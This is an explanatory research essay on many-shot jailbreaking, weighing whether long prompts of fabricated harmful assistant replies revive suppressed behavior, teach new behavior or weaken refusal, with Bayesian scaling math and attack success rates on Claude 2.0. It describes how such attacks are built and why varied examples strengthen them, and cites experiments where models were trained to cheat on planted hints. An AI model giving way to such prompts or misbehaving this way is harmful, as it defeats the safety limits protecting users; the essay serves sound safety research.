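# Does many-shot jailbreaking revive suppressed behavior or teach new behavior?

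## Many-shot jailbreaking and the three explanations of it

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model past the limits its developer trained into it. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with dozens or hundreds of made-up exchanges in which an assistant does the unwanted thing, then puts the real question at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reported that this worked on leading models of the day, including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Why it works is less clear. The most natural explanation is that the bad behavior was in the model all along, which would suggest that safety training in general suppresses such behavior without removing it.

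### Training, refusal and learning from a prompt

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developer first pretrains it on an enormous collection of text. The network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. The result is called a base model. Millière (2023) points out in *The Alignment Problem in Context* that a base model has no particular disposition to refuse anything. Given the title of a manual for something dangerous, it will probably continue with the manual, and the instructions may be accurate if the training text contained them. A base model is also a poor assistant. Early ones, such as the original GPT-3, often responded to a plain factual question by repeating it or producing variations on it.

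Developers fix both problems with further training, called fine-tuning. In instruction tuning, they train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network to predict their preferences. They then train the model to produce responses that this second network scores highly. They want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and being harmless includes declining some requests. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning meant to make a model refuse or avoid harmful behavior. A model that has gone through the whole fine-tuning process is called an instruct model.

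A model's weights stay fixed after training, but a prompt can still change what the model does. If a prompt contains a few English sentences, each followed by a French translation, and then an English sentence alone, the model will supply the French. This is called in-context learning, and its effect disappears when the prompt does. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found significant gains in performance when going from a few examples to hundreds or thousands. Prompts of that size had only just become possible. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) is a plain-language account of the jailbreak study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It puts a typical context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) at about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and at a million or more for some models a year later.

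### What a many-shot prompt looks like

Anil and colleagues built one of their data sets from 568 ordinary questions that people had written, such as whether the assistant knew anything about Cantonese opera. A "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has had no training in harmlessness, wrote an insulting reply to each. The researchers shuffled question-and-answer pairs like these, called shots, laid them out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and added one more innocent question. The model under attack had not written any of the insults that the conversation attributed to it. Across tasks that ranged from insults to violent and deceitful content, the attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 with five shots but worked consistently with 256.

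Many-shot jailbreaking does not seem to work on every language model of sufficient size and context length, although *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes it as general to such models. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tried prompts of up to 128 examples on four newer open models. Three answered more harmful requests as the share of harmful examples rose, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B kept refusing nearly as often as before. Susceptibility therefore depends on how the developer trained the model, which is a reason to ask what the training changed.

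### The inference from jailbreak to survival

The usual reasoning is that pretraining on internet text gave the model the bad behavior and safety training stopped it, so if the behavior returns after enough examples in the prompt, it must have been there the whole time. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) draws roughly the same conclusion about fine-tuning in general, that models "retain undesirable capabilities and knowledge" afterward. Its evidence is that jailbreaks work and that a small amount of further training on bad examples undoes the safety training.

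*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within a particular mathematical framework, that if a model has any nonzero probability of showing a behavior, some prompt will trigger it, with a probability that grows with the prompt's length. Training that weakens a behavior without removing it therefore leaves the model vulnerable to such prompts. But the theorem doesn't show that a behavior produced by a jailbreak must have survived training. That claim needs a separate argument, because a model could misbehave after 256 examples for some other reason.

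The model may also be picking up the behavior from the prompt, which contains 256 examples of it. This possibility is less of a concern, if it is one at all, with a jailbreak that contains an instruction but no examples.

Researchers' wording shifts between the two readings. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) describes conditions under which suppressed behaviors "reemerge", but elsewhere refers to the "re-learning" of behaviors that fine-tuning had suppressed. A behavior can reemerge only if it was still stored somewhere, but a model could relearn one that was not. Millière likewise suggests that an attack may force a model to "unlearn" its alignment in context, but later in the same paragraph cites evidence that fine-tuning only skews which task a model infers, leaving the old capabilities recoverable.

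### Revival, new learning and weakened refusal

The revival explanation is that the weights already held the behavior and the examples bring it back, mainly by identifying which kind of text or speaker the model should continue. This assumes something like the account in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), in which pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper mentions work from 2021 in which a prompt of fourteen sample conversations turned a base model into a rudimentary helpful assistant. If fourteen helpful conversations can select a helpful character, a few hundred rude ones might select a rude character, even despite safety training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits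 form early in pretraining, and that directions taken from a base model still steer its fine-tuned versions. This makes revival possible, but it does not establish that a many-shot prompt works through those directions.

The new-learning explanation is that the model acquires the behavior from the examples in the prompt. Millière reviews research finding that in-context learning resembles a hidden round of training that happens while the network processes the prompt. On that view, a prompt with 256 insults is somewhat like fine-tuning on 256 insults, and it could make a model rude even if nothing in its weights inclined it to be. Most of that research uses toy models and simplified tasks, so it is uncertain how well the comparison holds for commercial models.

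The weakened-refusal explanation is that the context stops the model from refusing, whether or not the context shows any harmful behavior. Refusal is a trained response, so it may fail on prompts unlike those in the training data. Millière makes this point about role-play attacks, which place a request in a setting far from typical harmful requests and also make the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to avoid harm. A very long prompt could be unusual enough by its length alone, and *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) is an empirical study of long-context vulnerabilities of this sort. But weakened refusal doesn't easily account for the insult data set. A question about Cantonese opera gives a model nothing to refuse, so removing refusal should still leave a polite answer. The explanation covers the insults only if "refusal" is broadened to mean any restraint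 that training put in place.

Revival and new learning both require examples that show the behavior or at least point to it, whereas weakened refusal would work even with irrelevant text. Revival, unlike new learning, also requires that the model learned the behavior earlier in training. The two can be hard to tell apart from the model's outputs, since in both cases more examples produce more of the behavior. Arora and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask more precisely whether training after pretraining changes only the prior, meaning the probability a language model gives a behavior before it has seen any examples, or also changes what the language model knows about the behavior.

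### Knowledge, ability and tendency

"The behavior survived" is ambiguous in another way, because at least three things could be latent in a model that refuses: the knowledge required for a harmful answer, the ability to write that kind of text, and the tendency to write it when asked.

Evaluators already distinguish a model's tendencies from its capabilities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as its behavioral tendencies. A model may therefore know how to give dangerous instructions but refrain from doing so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures propensities on a separate scale. Its experiments pushed six model families toward or away from particular tendencies and measured how far each one moved.

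Knowledge and ability can also be separated, though less obviously. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes a form of pretraining that keeps risky tokens in the text the model processes but treats them differently from safe ones in the training objective, so that the model does not learn to generate them. In a test with documents about invented entities, the resulting models answered questions about the entities accurately and still avoided producing their names. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removes documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data to test whether the model then durably lacks the information, a step that would be unnecessary if teaching a model to refuse also made it forget.

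A request for lock-picking instructions might follow a few hundred examples that have nothing to do with locks. Because the prompt contains no facts about locks, a correct answer must use facts from the model's weights, and the new-learning explanation is wrong about where the knowledge came from. The examples could still have taught the model to be willing to answer, or uncovered a willingness it already had, or the length of the prompt could have weakened the refusal. In a similar experiment, Anil and colleagues got harmful answers to questions about deception from prompts whose examples covered every harmful category except deception. Such a result is consistent with both the claim that the model still knew how to answer and the claim that the prompt made it willing.

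Insults, by contrast, require almost no knowledge. Any fluent model can presumably write one, so the uncertainty is almost entirely about its tendency to do so. In other cases, a prompt could supply the missing knowledge. Anil and colleagues speculate that a model unable to give certain dangerous instructions might be able to do so with several textbooks in its context window.

Of the three, tendency seems the easiest to change. When the same researchers put warning text before and after a 205-shot prompt, the share of harmful answers fell from 61% to 2%, even though all the examples were still there. Most of the headline numbers also measure tendency. Dai and Patel, for instance, count every response that is not a refusal as compliance, so a confident answer full of errors scores the same as an accurate one. A rise on that measure is therefore evidence about the tendency to comply, but little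 evidence about whether dangerous knowledge survived safety training.

### The behavior that returns may be helpfulness

The inference that the suppressed behavior survived also assumes that it dates from pretraining, but it may have been learned later, during instruction tuning. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun et al., 2023) showed that several popular models whose instruction tuning stressed only helpfulness were highly unsafe, because a perfectly helpful model follows malicious instructions as readily as any others. Adding 3% safety examples, a few hundred demonstrations, to the tuning data made models substantially safer. This suggests that a model first learns to help with everything and then learns to make an exception for harmful requests. A jailbreak that cancels the exception would restore the model's ordinary helpfulness and apply it to a harmful request.

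That is quite different from bringing back a malicious character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports results for a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and was rewarded for answering every query. The model scored 7% on a test of misaligned behavior because of lapses in a few narrow areas, but it showed no general misalignment.

If many-shot prompts worked by making a model more cooperative in general, examples of an assistant helping with innocent requests should have some of the same effect. Dai and Patel added harmless examples while holding the number of harmful ones fixed. Harmful compliance fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, did not change significantly in OLMo-3.1-32B, and rose very slightly in GPT-OSS-20B. General cooperativeness is therefore a poor account of how these prompts work. However, harmless examples did raise harmful compliance in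 an earlier checkpoint of the OLMo model, taken after supervised fine-tuning but before training on preferences between responses. These results don't rule out the idea that many-shot prompts revive helpfulness. A model that already helps with innocent requests learns nothing from seeing more of them, and it may take harmful examples to cancel the exception for harmful requests. Insults are again the clearer case, because no amount of helpfulness would make a model answer a question about opera with an insult.

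### Removed or hidden

If many-shot jailbreaking revives suppressed behavior, a model that passes every ordinary safety test may still carry the behavior in its weights, and the remedy is deeper training or cleaner pretraining data. If it teaches new behavior, a successful attack doesn't show that safety training left the behavior in place, because the same prompt would also work on a model that never had it. The remedy would have to limit what models learn from context, but that learning is also what makes them useful. If the attack weakens refusal, the model's underlying knowledge and abilities may be unchanged, and the remedy is to make refusal hold in long and unusual prompts.

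Two models can refuse equally often and still differ. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen1.5 at each of three sizes. One copy went straight to safety training, while the other was trained on 1,000 harmful examples before the same safety training. Both ended up answering almost none of the harmful requests on a standard test. When the researchers then trained both on harmful examples, the copy with the earlier harmful training stopped refusing faster at all three sizes. Before that last step, a method for translating the network's intermediate states into words had also found more terms for harmful goals and means in that copy, though the difference averaged at most about a tenth of a word per list of twenty. The comparison is useful because both copies can learn from the new examples, but only one has earlier harmful behavior to recover.

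How well a behavior stays suppressed also depends on the method used to suppress it. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints. The cheating model switched to the hinted wrong answer on 70.3% of the questions it otherwise got right. Supervised fine-tuning on honest answers cut that to 5.9%, below the original model's 26.1%. But He and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning often left misbehavior easy to reactivate with further training. Their own method starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering, and the resulting suppression lasted longer in most settings. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, supervised fine-tuning held up better against a large amount of retraining on cheating.

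Both experiments brought the behavior back by changing the weights. A many-shot prompt doesn't change the weights, so it is still unclear whether it exposes the same behavior left hidden in the model.

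## What theory predicts under each explanation

Revival has the best-developed mathematics of the three explanations. Several research groups treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference, the standard way to update the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. The hypotheses are the kinds of text in the model's pretraining data, and the shots are the evidence. New learning has a rival theory, based on circuits that copy patterns from the prompt. Weakened refusal has hardly any theory of its own, although part of the copying theory also fits it.

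### In-context learning as a guess about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are coherent. A biography remains a biography throughout, so a network that infers what kind of document it is processing will predict the next word better. They call this hidden property of a document a concept. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then starts a sentence about Marie Curie, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On their account, the model had already learned to match people with nationalities from biographical text, and the two statements only indicated that this was the task.

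The model's probability for an output is then an average of the output's probabilities under each concept, weighted by how probable each concept is given the prompt. As examples accumulate, one concept gets nearly all the weight. But prompts don't resemble pretraining documents, since no ordinary biography jumps from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still settles on the right concept, given enough examples, if each example provides more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. The inputs provide some of this information too, so both the harmful questions and the answers in a many-shot prompt could count as evidence about the kind of conversation.

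The proof assumes that the concept behind the prompt is one of those in the pretraining data. Xie and colleagues tested this assumption by training small networks on an artificial language with five concepts, using 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens. When the prompts came from those concepts, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When they came from five new concepts, in-context learning failed. It also failed in a network trained on random text that contained every possible pair of neighboring tokens, so exposure to every pair was not enough to produce it.

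If commercial models worked this way, many-shot jailbreaking could only revive suppressed behavior, not teach new behavior. But learning to distinguish five concepts puts little pressure on a network to develop a general method for learning new ones, while training on much of the internet may well create that pressure. Even the small networks were only roughly Bayesian. Their accuracy differed by 10 to 40% depending on the order of the same four examples, whereas a learner that weighed each example independently would give the same answer in any order.

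### The two-task law, step by step

Arora and colleagues turn this account into a formula for how the probability of a behavior grows with the number of shots. Their general version allows any number of tasks, but a jailbreak can be represented with two, a "bad" task in which the assistant misbehaves and a "good" task in which it behaves. Let ρ be the prior probability of the bad task, so the good task has prior probability 1 − ρ. Let b be the probability of a given bad example under the bad task, and g its probability under the good task.

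After a single bad shot, Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior by the probability that the task assigns to the shot. The bad task now has weight ρb and the good task has weight (1 − ρ)g. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the updated probabilities.

For n shots, the multiplication happens n times. Arora and colleagues assume that the shots are independent once the task is fixed, and also that they are identical, so each contributes the same factor. The weights become ρbⁿ and (1 − ρ)gⁿ, and their ratio gives the odds:

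odds of the bad task after n shots = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (b / g)ⁿ

The next answer depends on which task the model is following. Its probability of being bad is the average of b and g, weighted by the current probabilities of the two tasks:

probability of a bad answer = [ρbⁿ⁺¹ + (1 − ρ)gⁿ⁺¹] / [ρbⁿ + (1 − ρ)gⁿ]

Real shots are many tokens long and some are more informative than others, so Arora and colleagues replace n with Kn and fit K to the data. If K is 0.5, two shots count as one.

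Suppose that each shot has probability 0.9 under the bad task and 0.3 under the good one. Each shot then triples the odds of the bad task. If those odds start at one in a million, they reach about 0.53 after 12 shots and 1.59 after 13, so the bad task becomes more likely than the good one at the thirteenth shot. If they start at one in a trillion, this happens at the twenty-sixth. If the prior is zero, the odds stay at zero no matter how many shots are added.

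The 30% figure is unrealistic, since a well-behaved assistant would hardly give a bad answer that often. However, only the ratio of b to g affects the odds, and a long reply has a tiny probability under either task. In real models too, a low prior gives little protection. Making the bad task a million times less likely only doubled the number of shots the attack needed. To withstand 256 such shots, a developer would have to lower the starting odds to about one in 10¹²². A prior of exactly zero would also stop the attack, as would training that brought b close to g, because the examples would then provide almost no evidence for either task.

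Thirteen shots is far fewer than the attacks on Claude 2.0 required. The formula can easily fit the larger number, though it may be too flexible. Setting K to 0.05 raises the predicted number of shots from 13 to 252. If instead each shot multiplies the odds by 1.05 rather than 3, the prediction rises to 284.

The shape of the curve is harder to adjust. In the worked example, the probability of a bad answer starts at 0.30, reaches only 0.33 after ten shots, then climbs to 0.67 after 13 and 0.89 after 16. From there, the gap to 0.9 shrinks by a factor of three with every shot. Anil and colleagues report a power law for many-shot jailbreaking, which would close the gap much more slowly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reconciles the two curves by letting evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples.

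The law also has no term for new learning, so it describes only revival. It holds b fixed, which means the model's knowledge of the bad behavior never improves, however many examples it processes. If a model did learn from the shots, the fitted values of K or the priors would probably absorb the effect, and the fit might still look good. Arora and colleagues found that non-Bayesian curves fit about equally well, and they conclude only that real models are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation.

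### Any behavior the model gives some probability

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* uses the same arithmetic to prove that, for any behavior with nonzero probability, some prompt can trigger it. Wolf, Wies and colleagues score every sentence for a behavior from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved component, with weight 1 − α.

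Two more quantities complete the setup. The number β is a minimum for how strongly each new sentence from the bad component favors that component over the good one, on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. The number γ is a negative score that the bad component's average never exceeds, whatever the prompt. The theorem states that some prompt will push the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, for any small margin ε, and that the prompt need only be this many sentences long:

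(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The prompt consists of sentences sampled from the bad component. Each sentence multiplies the odds of that component by at least e^β on average, so the required prompt length depends on the starting weight only through its logarithm, as in the worked example.

For two behaviors in Llama 2 models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula then predicts a prompt length of two to seven sentences. Since nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, they tested the prediction by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and feeding the copy's sentences to the original. The original lost its agreeableness after roughly three sentences, about the predicted length. This is weak evidence for revival in particular, because the disagreeable sentences came from a separately trained model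 and could have worked by teaching the behavior just as well as by reviving it.

The theorem requires more than a model giving a behavior some probability. The bad component must also stay bad under any prompt and stay distinguishable from the good one. Without these conditions, the theorem would cover every behavior, because language models give nearly every string of tokens at least a minute probability. For example, a model could have a one-in-a-million chance of being rude at every sentence, regardless of what came before. It gives rudeness some probability, but a thousand rude sentences in the prompt would not make the next one more likely to be rude. The theorem does not apply to this model because no part of it is consistently rude.

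The main question is therefore whether safety training leaves behind a persistent pattern of bad behavior or only scattered slips. Under the revival explanation, a persistent pattern survives. The theorem shows that if it does, a prompt can elicit it, but Wolf and colleagues leave open whether real models split into components in this way.

When the user writes only their own side of a conversation, the model's polite replies are evidence for the good component, and the user needs extra text to outweigh them. A many-shot attacker avoids this by writing the assistant's replies too. In a less settled result, Wolf and colleagues estimated β to be about five times larger in the chat model than in the base model for both behaviors they tested. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behavior. Because the whole formula is divided by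 β, such training could in principle shorten the prompt an attacker needs.

### Copying without stored misbehavior

None of this is necessary if a model can continue the pattern in its prompt. Language models contain attention heads, which let the computation at one token draw on earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes one kind, the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If the current token has occurred before, an induction head finds the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next.

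*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit takes two layers. A head in the earlier layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it. A head in the later layer finds a record that matches the current token and retrieves the token carrying that record. The paper's experiments use a minimal network, with two attention layers of one head each, which learns to label an item using item-and-label pairs earlier in the prompt.

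Researchers identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens. These sequences were not in the training data, so whatever the head adds to the prediction comes from the prompt. The test shows that models have a mechanism for continuing patterns that were not in their training data, but it does not show that this mechanism can produce insults. A new insult in reply to a new question about opera repeats nothing word for word, so the mechanism would have to copy something more abstract.

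*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that induction heads play a major part in this looser kind of in-context learning, in large models as well as small ones. The early evidence came from networks of one to three layers. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), these networks became better at using long contexts at the same time as induction heads formed, and removing the heads made them worse at it. The 2025 paper compares induction heads with a competing candidate, function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task the examples share.

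### Two toy mechanisms for a power law

Anil and colleagues use a simplified model of this kind to study why their curves follow power laws. A single attention head takes a value from each shot and passes the average to the final question. The rest of the network combines that average with the question to produce an answer. As shots accumulate, the average approaches a limit, and how fast it does so determines the shape of the curve. Anil and colleagues find two mechanisms that give a power law.

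One is dilution. The head also attends to a marker at the very start of the text. If the marker gets as much attention as c shots, its share of the attention after n shots is c / (n + c). If c is 20, the share is a half after 20 shots, a tenth after 180 and a hundredth after 1,980. For large n, the share falls in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with exponent 1.

The other mechanism is averaging. In a prompt that pairs objects with their colors, each shot contains the shared message "name the color" and a message of its own, such as "say red". The individual messages tend to cancel as the head averages over more shots, and the remainder typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Anil and colleagues therefore gave an exponent of 1/2 for varied shots, and 1 only for exact repetition, in an early version of their paper released in April 2024. In the later conference version, they average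 the attack's success over many randomly drawn prompts. The remainders that help the attack then cancel those that hurt it, to a first approximation, and the remaining error shrinks like 1/n. The measured curves are also averages over many prompts, so an exponent of 1 seems the fairer prediction for them.

Arora and colleagues infer that the toy model does not capture the real mechanism, because curves from real models flatten at both very few and very many shots, while a power law flattens only at very many. This inference seems hasty, at least for dilution, because the full expression c / (n + c) is also nearly flat while n is small compared with c, and becomes a power law only later. Exponents well away from 1 would be a more serious problem for the toy model. Anil and colleagues did not test either mechanism in a real network.

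The toy model can produce exact repetition without any stored misbehavior. When the shots vary, the averaging head delivers something like "name the color", and the later layers must be able to carry it out. If the message is "insult the user", the later layers must already be able to produce insults, and they could even contain a ready-made rude character for the message to select. The averaging mechanism therefore fits revival and new learning equally well.

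The other version of new learning, in which the prompt acts like a round of fine-tuning, makes a prediction about the model's internal states. According to *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), the model's representation of the final question drifts further from the region associated with refusal as the number of shots grows. But weakened refusal would also be expected to cause this drift.

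Dilution could also explain how refusal weakens, though Anil and colleagues do not use it that way. Suppose that refusal depends on attention to something near the start of the text, such as the developer's instructions. Every added passage would take some of that attention away, whether it was an insult or a recipe. The effects would still differ in the limit, because harmful shots also pull the head's output toward harmful behavior, whereas recipes only remove an influence that favored refusing.

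### Where revival and new learning meet

The Bayesian account has so far covered specific tasks such as "insult the user", but a model can also learn a much more general task from pretraining text, "continue as this assistant has been behaving". Characters in novels and people in online discussions are fairly consistent, and a model that predicts their words well must have learned this. Such a model would follow 256 insults in a prompt with a 257th, even if it had never stored a rude assistant persona.

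Suppose such a model assumes that each speaker has a fixed rate of rudeness and uses standard probability theory to estimate it from the conversation. Before any examples, its estimate is one rude reply in a thousand, with about the same weight as a record of 1,000 earlier replies from the speaker, one of them rude. After n rude replies in a row, the estimate is (n + 1) / (n + 1,000), which is 9% after 99 shots, 20% after 256 and 50% after 998.

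The probability of a polite reply is 999 / (n + 1,000), which has nearly the same form as the marker's share of attention in the toy model. A Bayesian learner with a continuous range of possible speakers therefore produces a power law with exponent 1, as the copying mechanism does, so the shape of the curve alone can't show whether a model infers or copies. The earlier example switched suddenly because it had only two possible tasks.

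It is also unclear whether this learner revives old behavior or learns new behavior. One could say it revives something, because its expectation that speakers are consistent came from pretraining, but it got the rudeness from the prompt. The same calculation would work for an assistant that ended every reply with the name of a vegetable, though presumably no training document contains such an assistant. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that their theory might extend to unseen concepts, because a model that has learned general operations, such as copying and reordering, could apply them to combinations that were not in its training data.

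The two explanations therefore overlap, and they differ in how specific the stored behavior is. Safety training has failed at its purpose if "be cruel to users" survives it, but it is no surprise if "stay consistent with the conversation" does. Researchers make a related distinction between task recognition, in which a model uses examples to identify a task it knows from pretraining, and task learning, in which it learns an input-output rule from the examples.

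The merger does not extend to knowledge, since a habit of consistency cannot supply facts that neither the prompt nor the weights contain.

### From the theories to testable predictions

The two explanations predict different results only if "revival" means the return of a specific behavior and "new learning" includes the general habit of continuing a pattern. Even then, some predictions depend on details.

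Harmless examples are one such case. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) write the Bayesian account as a running total. It starts at the logarithm of the prior odds of the harmful mode, rises with each harmful example and falls with each harmless one, which counts as evidence against that mode. On this view, a prompt with equal numbers of equally strong examples of both kinds leaves the total where it started, however long the prompt is.

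Whether a harmless example counts as evidence depends on the alternatives. A polite answer about opera is strong evidence against a character who insults everyone, but no evidence against one who complies with every request, because that character would also have answered politely. A refusal would be strong evidence against the compliant character. If that character refuses one time in a million, and a safe assistant nearly always refuses in the same situation, one refusal cancels about 13 shots of the worked example. This may be part of why a single safety demonstration at the end of the prompt substantially reduced attack success in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, though one refusal would not cancel hundreds of shots that strong.

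Copying theories make a slightly different prediction for mixed prompts. An averaging head responds to the share of harmful examples, so if three-quarters of a prompt's examples are harmful, the effect should level off below full strength. The running total depends on the surplus of harmful examples, so a long enough prompt with the same mix should eventually succeed completely.

When the examples and the final question cover different topics, the prediction depends on how broad a character the examples suggest. If the model assigns some probability to an assistant who misbehaves only on discrimination and some to one who misbehaves on everything, examples about discrimination are equally probable under both. No number of them can change the two characters' relative probability, so the model may still refuse a question about deception. Examples on many topics quickly rule out the narrow character.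 Zhang and colleagues also predict that varied topics make a stronger attack, but they get this by assuming a penalty for similar examples, so their version doesn't follow from Bayes' rule alone. Varied topics would also work better if the model were learning new behavior, because a rule learned from one topic may not generalize.

Examining a model's internal states should in principle be the most direct test, but the obvious measurements are ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues grouped the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, under different sets of examples. Two clusters described the states better than one, three or four, which fits their view that the model has a safe mode and a harmful mode. But a model that had only just learned to misbehave from its prompt might well produce two clusters too. A more informative result would be that the harmful state matches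 one already present in the base model, or that blocking the copying circuits stops the attack.

The table assumes a prompt with many harmful shots except where the test replaces them.

| Test | Revival of a specific behavior | New learning from the prompt | Weakened refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless examples | They reduce harmful behavior if the bad character would not have written them, and otherwise change little | They reduce it, according to their share of the prompt | On their own, they increase harmful answers about as much as any text of equal length |
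| Meaningless filler in place of the shots | Little or no effect, since filler is not evidence of a bad character | No effect, since there is no harmful pattern to continue | Harmful answers increase with length |
| Examples on a different topic from the question | They work if they suggest a generally bad character, so varied topics work best | They work to the extent that the learned pattern generalizes, and less well than matching examples | They work as well as matching examples |
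| Arbitrary new rules | The model fails to follow them, however many shots it gets | The model follows them, more reliably with more shots | No improvement, since following a new rule takes more than not refusing |
| Behavior absent from training | It never appears | It appears if the prompt contains what is needed to produce it | It does not appear, since there is nothing for refusal to hold back |
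| Internal states | The model moves into a state that was already present before safety training | The change builds up with the shots, reflects their particular content and depends on circuits that read from them | Activity linked to refusal falls even without harmful examples, and no bad character need appear |

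## How success grows with the number of examples, before and after safety training

Safety training makes a model less likely to misbehave, while a many-shot prompt raises that likelihood. Researchers can measure both effects by plotting the likelihood of misbehavior against the number of shots at different stages of training. If training only lowers the starting probability of a stored behavior, the curve should begin lower and then climb about as fast as before. Anil and colleagues found roughly this in Claude 2.0. But a model with no stored misbehavior might produce the same curve if it could learn the behavior from the prompt.

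### What the founding study measured

Anil and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0 and used three families of task. The first consisted of requests that break the usage policies of large AI companies, such as requests for help with fraud or disinformation. The second consisted of yes-or-no personality questions, which a jailbroken model answers as a psychopath or a narcissist might. The third was the set of innocent questions with insulting replies. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on the psychopathy questions.

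One measure of success is the attack success rate, the share of requests that the model answers harmfully. For the policy-breaking requests, the researchers had Claude 2.0 itself sort refusals from harmful answers, and its verdicts matched human labels in 98% of 2,000 test cases. The other measure is the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer written in advance. It can detect a rise in that answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, which is too small to notice in a sample of a few hundred answers.

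On the policy-breaking requests, Claude 2.0 answered harmfully at these rates:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates were still rising at 205 shots, when the prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long, but Claude 2.0 still refused most of the violent and hateful requests. Insults were easier to elicit. About 8 shots produced them in more than half of the replies, although it took 256 to pass 90%. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time after about 128 shots.

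These success rates rise gradually, while the two-task Bayesian law predicts a sudden switch. This is only weak evidence against the law, because each rate is an average over many prompts. If each prompt switched suddenly but at a different point, the average would still rise smoothly.

A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best attack in HarmBench's own tests of that model succeeded on 2%.

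### The power law

On all three families of task, the average negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer fell along a power law:

average negative log-likelihood after n shots = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets where the curve starts, the exponent α sets how fast it falls, and K is the floor it approaches. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and slope −α. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as the likelihood with no examples, but strictly C is the fitted value at one example, because the formula has no finite value at zero.

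For example, if K = 0, C = 8 and α = 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, the negative log-likelihood of the bad answer after one shot is 8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or a probability of about 1 in 3,000. After 16 shots it is 2 nats, or a probability of 14%. After 256 shots it is 8/√256 = 0.5 nats, or a probability of 61%.

Suppose that safety training then doubles C to 16. The probability of the bad answer after one shot drops to about 1 in 9 million, which is 3,000 times lower than before training. But the curve still reaches 0.5 nats at 1,024 shots, so the attacker needs only four times as many examples as before.

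Lowering the exponent α has a much larger effect than raising the intercept C. If C stays at 8 and α falls to 0.25, the model needs 65,536 shots to reach 0.5 nats. Raising the floor K to 3 would cap the probability at about 5%, however long the prompt. Anil and colleagues therefore look for defenses that lower the exponent or raise the floor, since a higher intercept only delays the attack.

Under the two-task Bayesian law, lowering the prior with everything else fixed adds the same number of shots at every level of success, whereas doubling C multiplies the number of shots. In the example, doubling C adds 192 shots at 1 nat (from 64 to 256) and 768 shots at 0.5 nats. Measuring how many shots safety training adds at several levels of success would therefore test whether it acts like a change of prior, and would probably be more informative than comparing how well the formulas fit.

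The plain power law is less accurate with few shots. On the psychopathy questions, Anil and colleagues got a better fit by adding one parameter that keeps the curve nearly flat until the number of shots reaches a certain scale, after which the curve falls as a power law.

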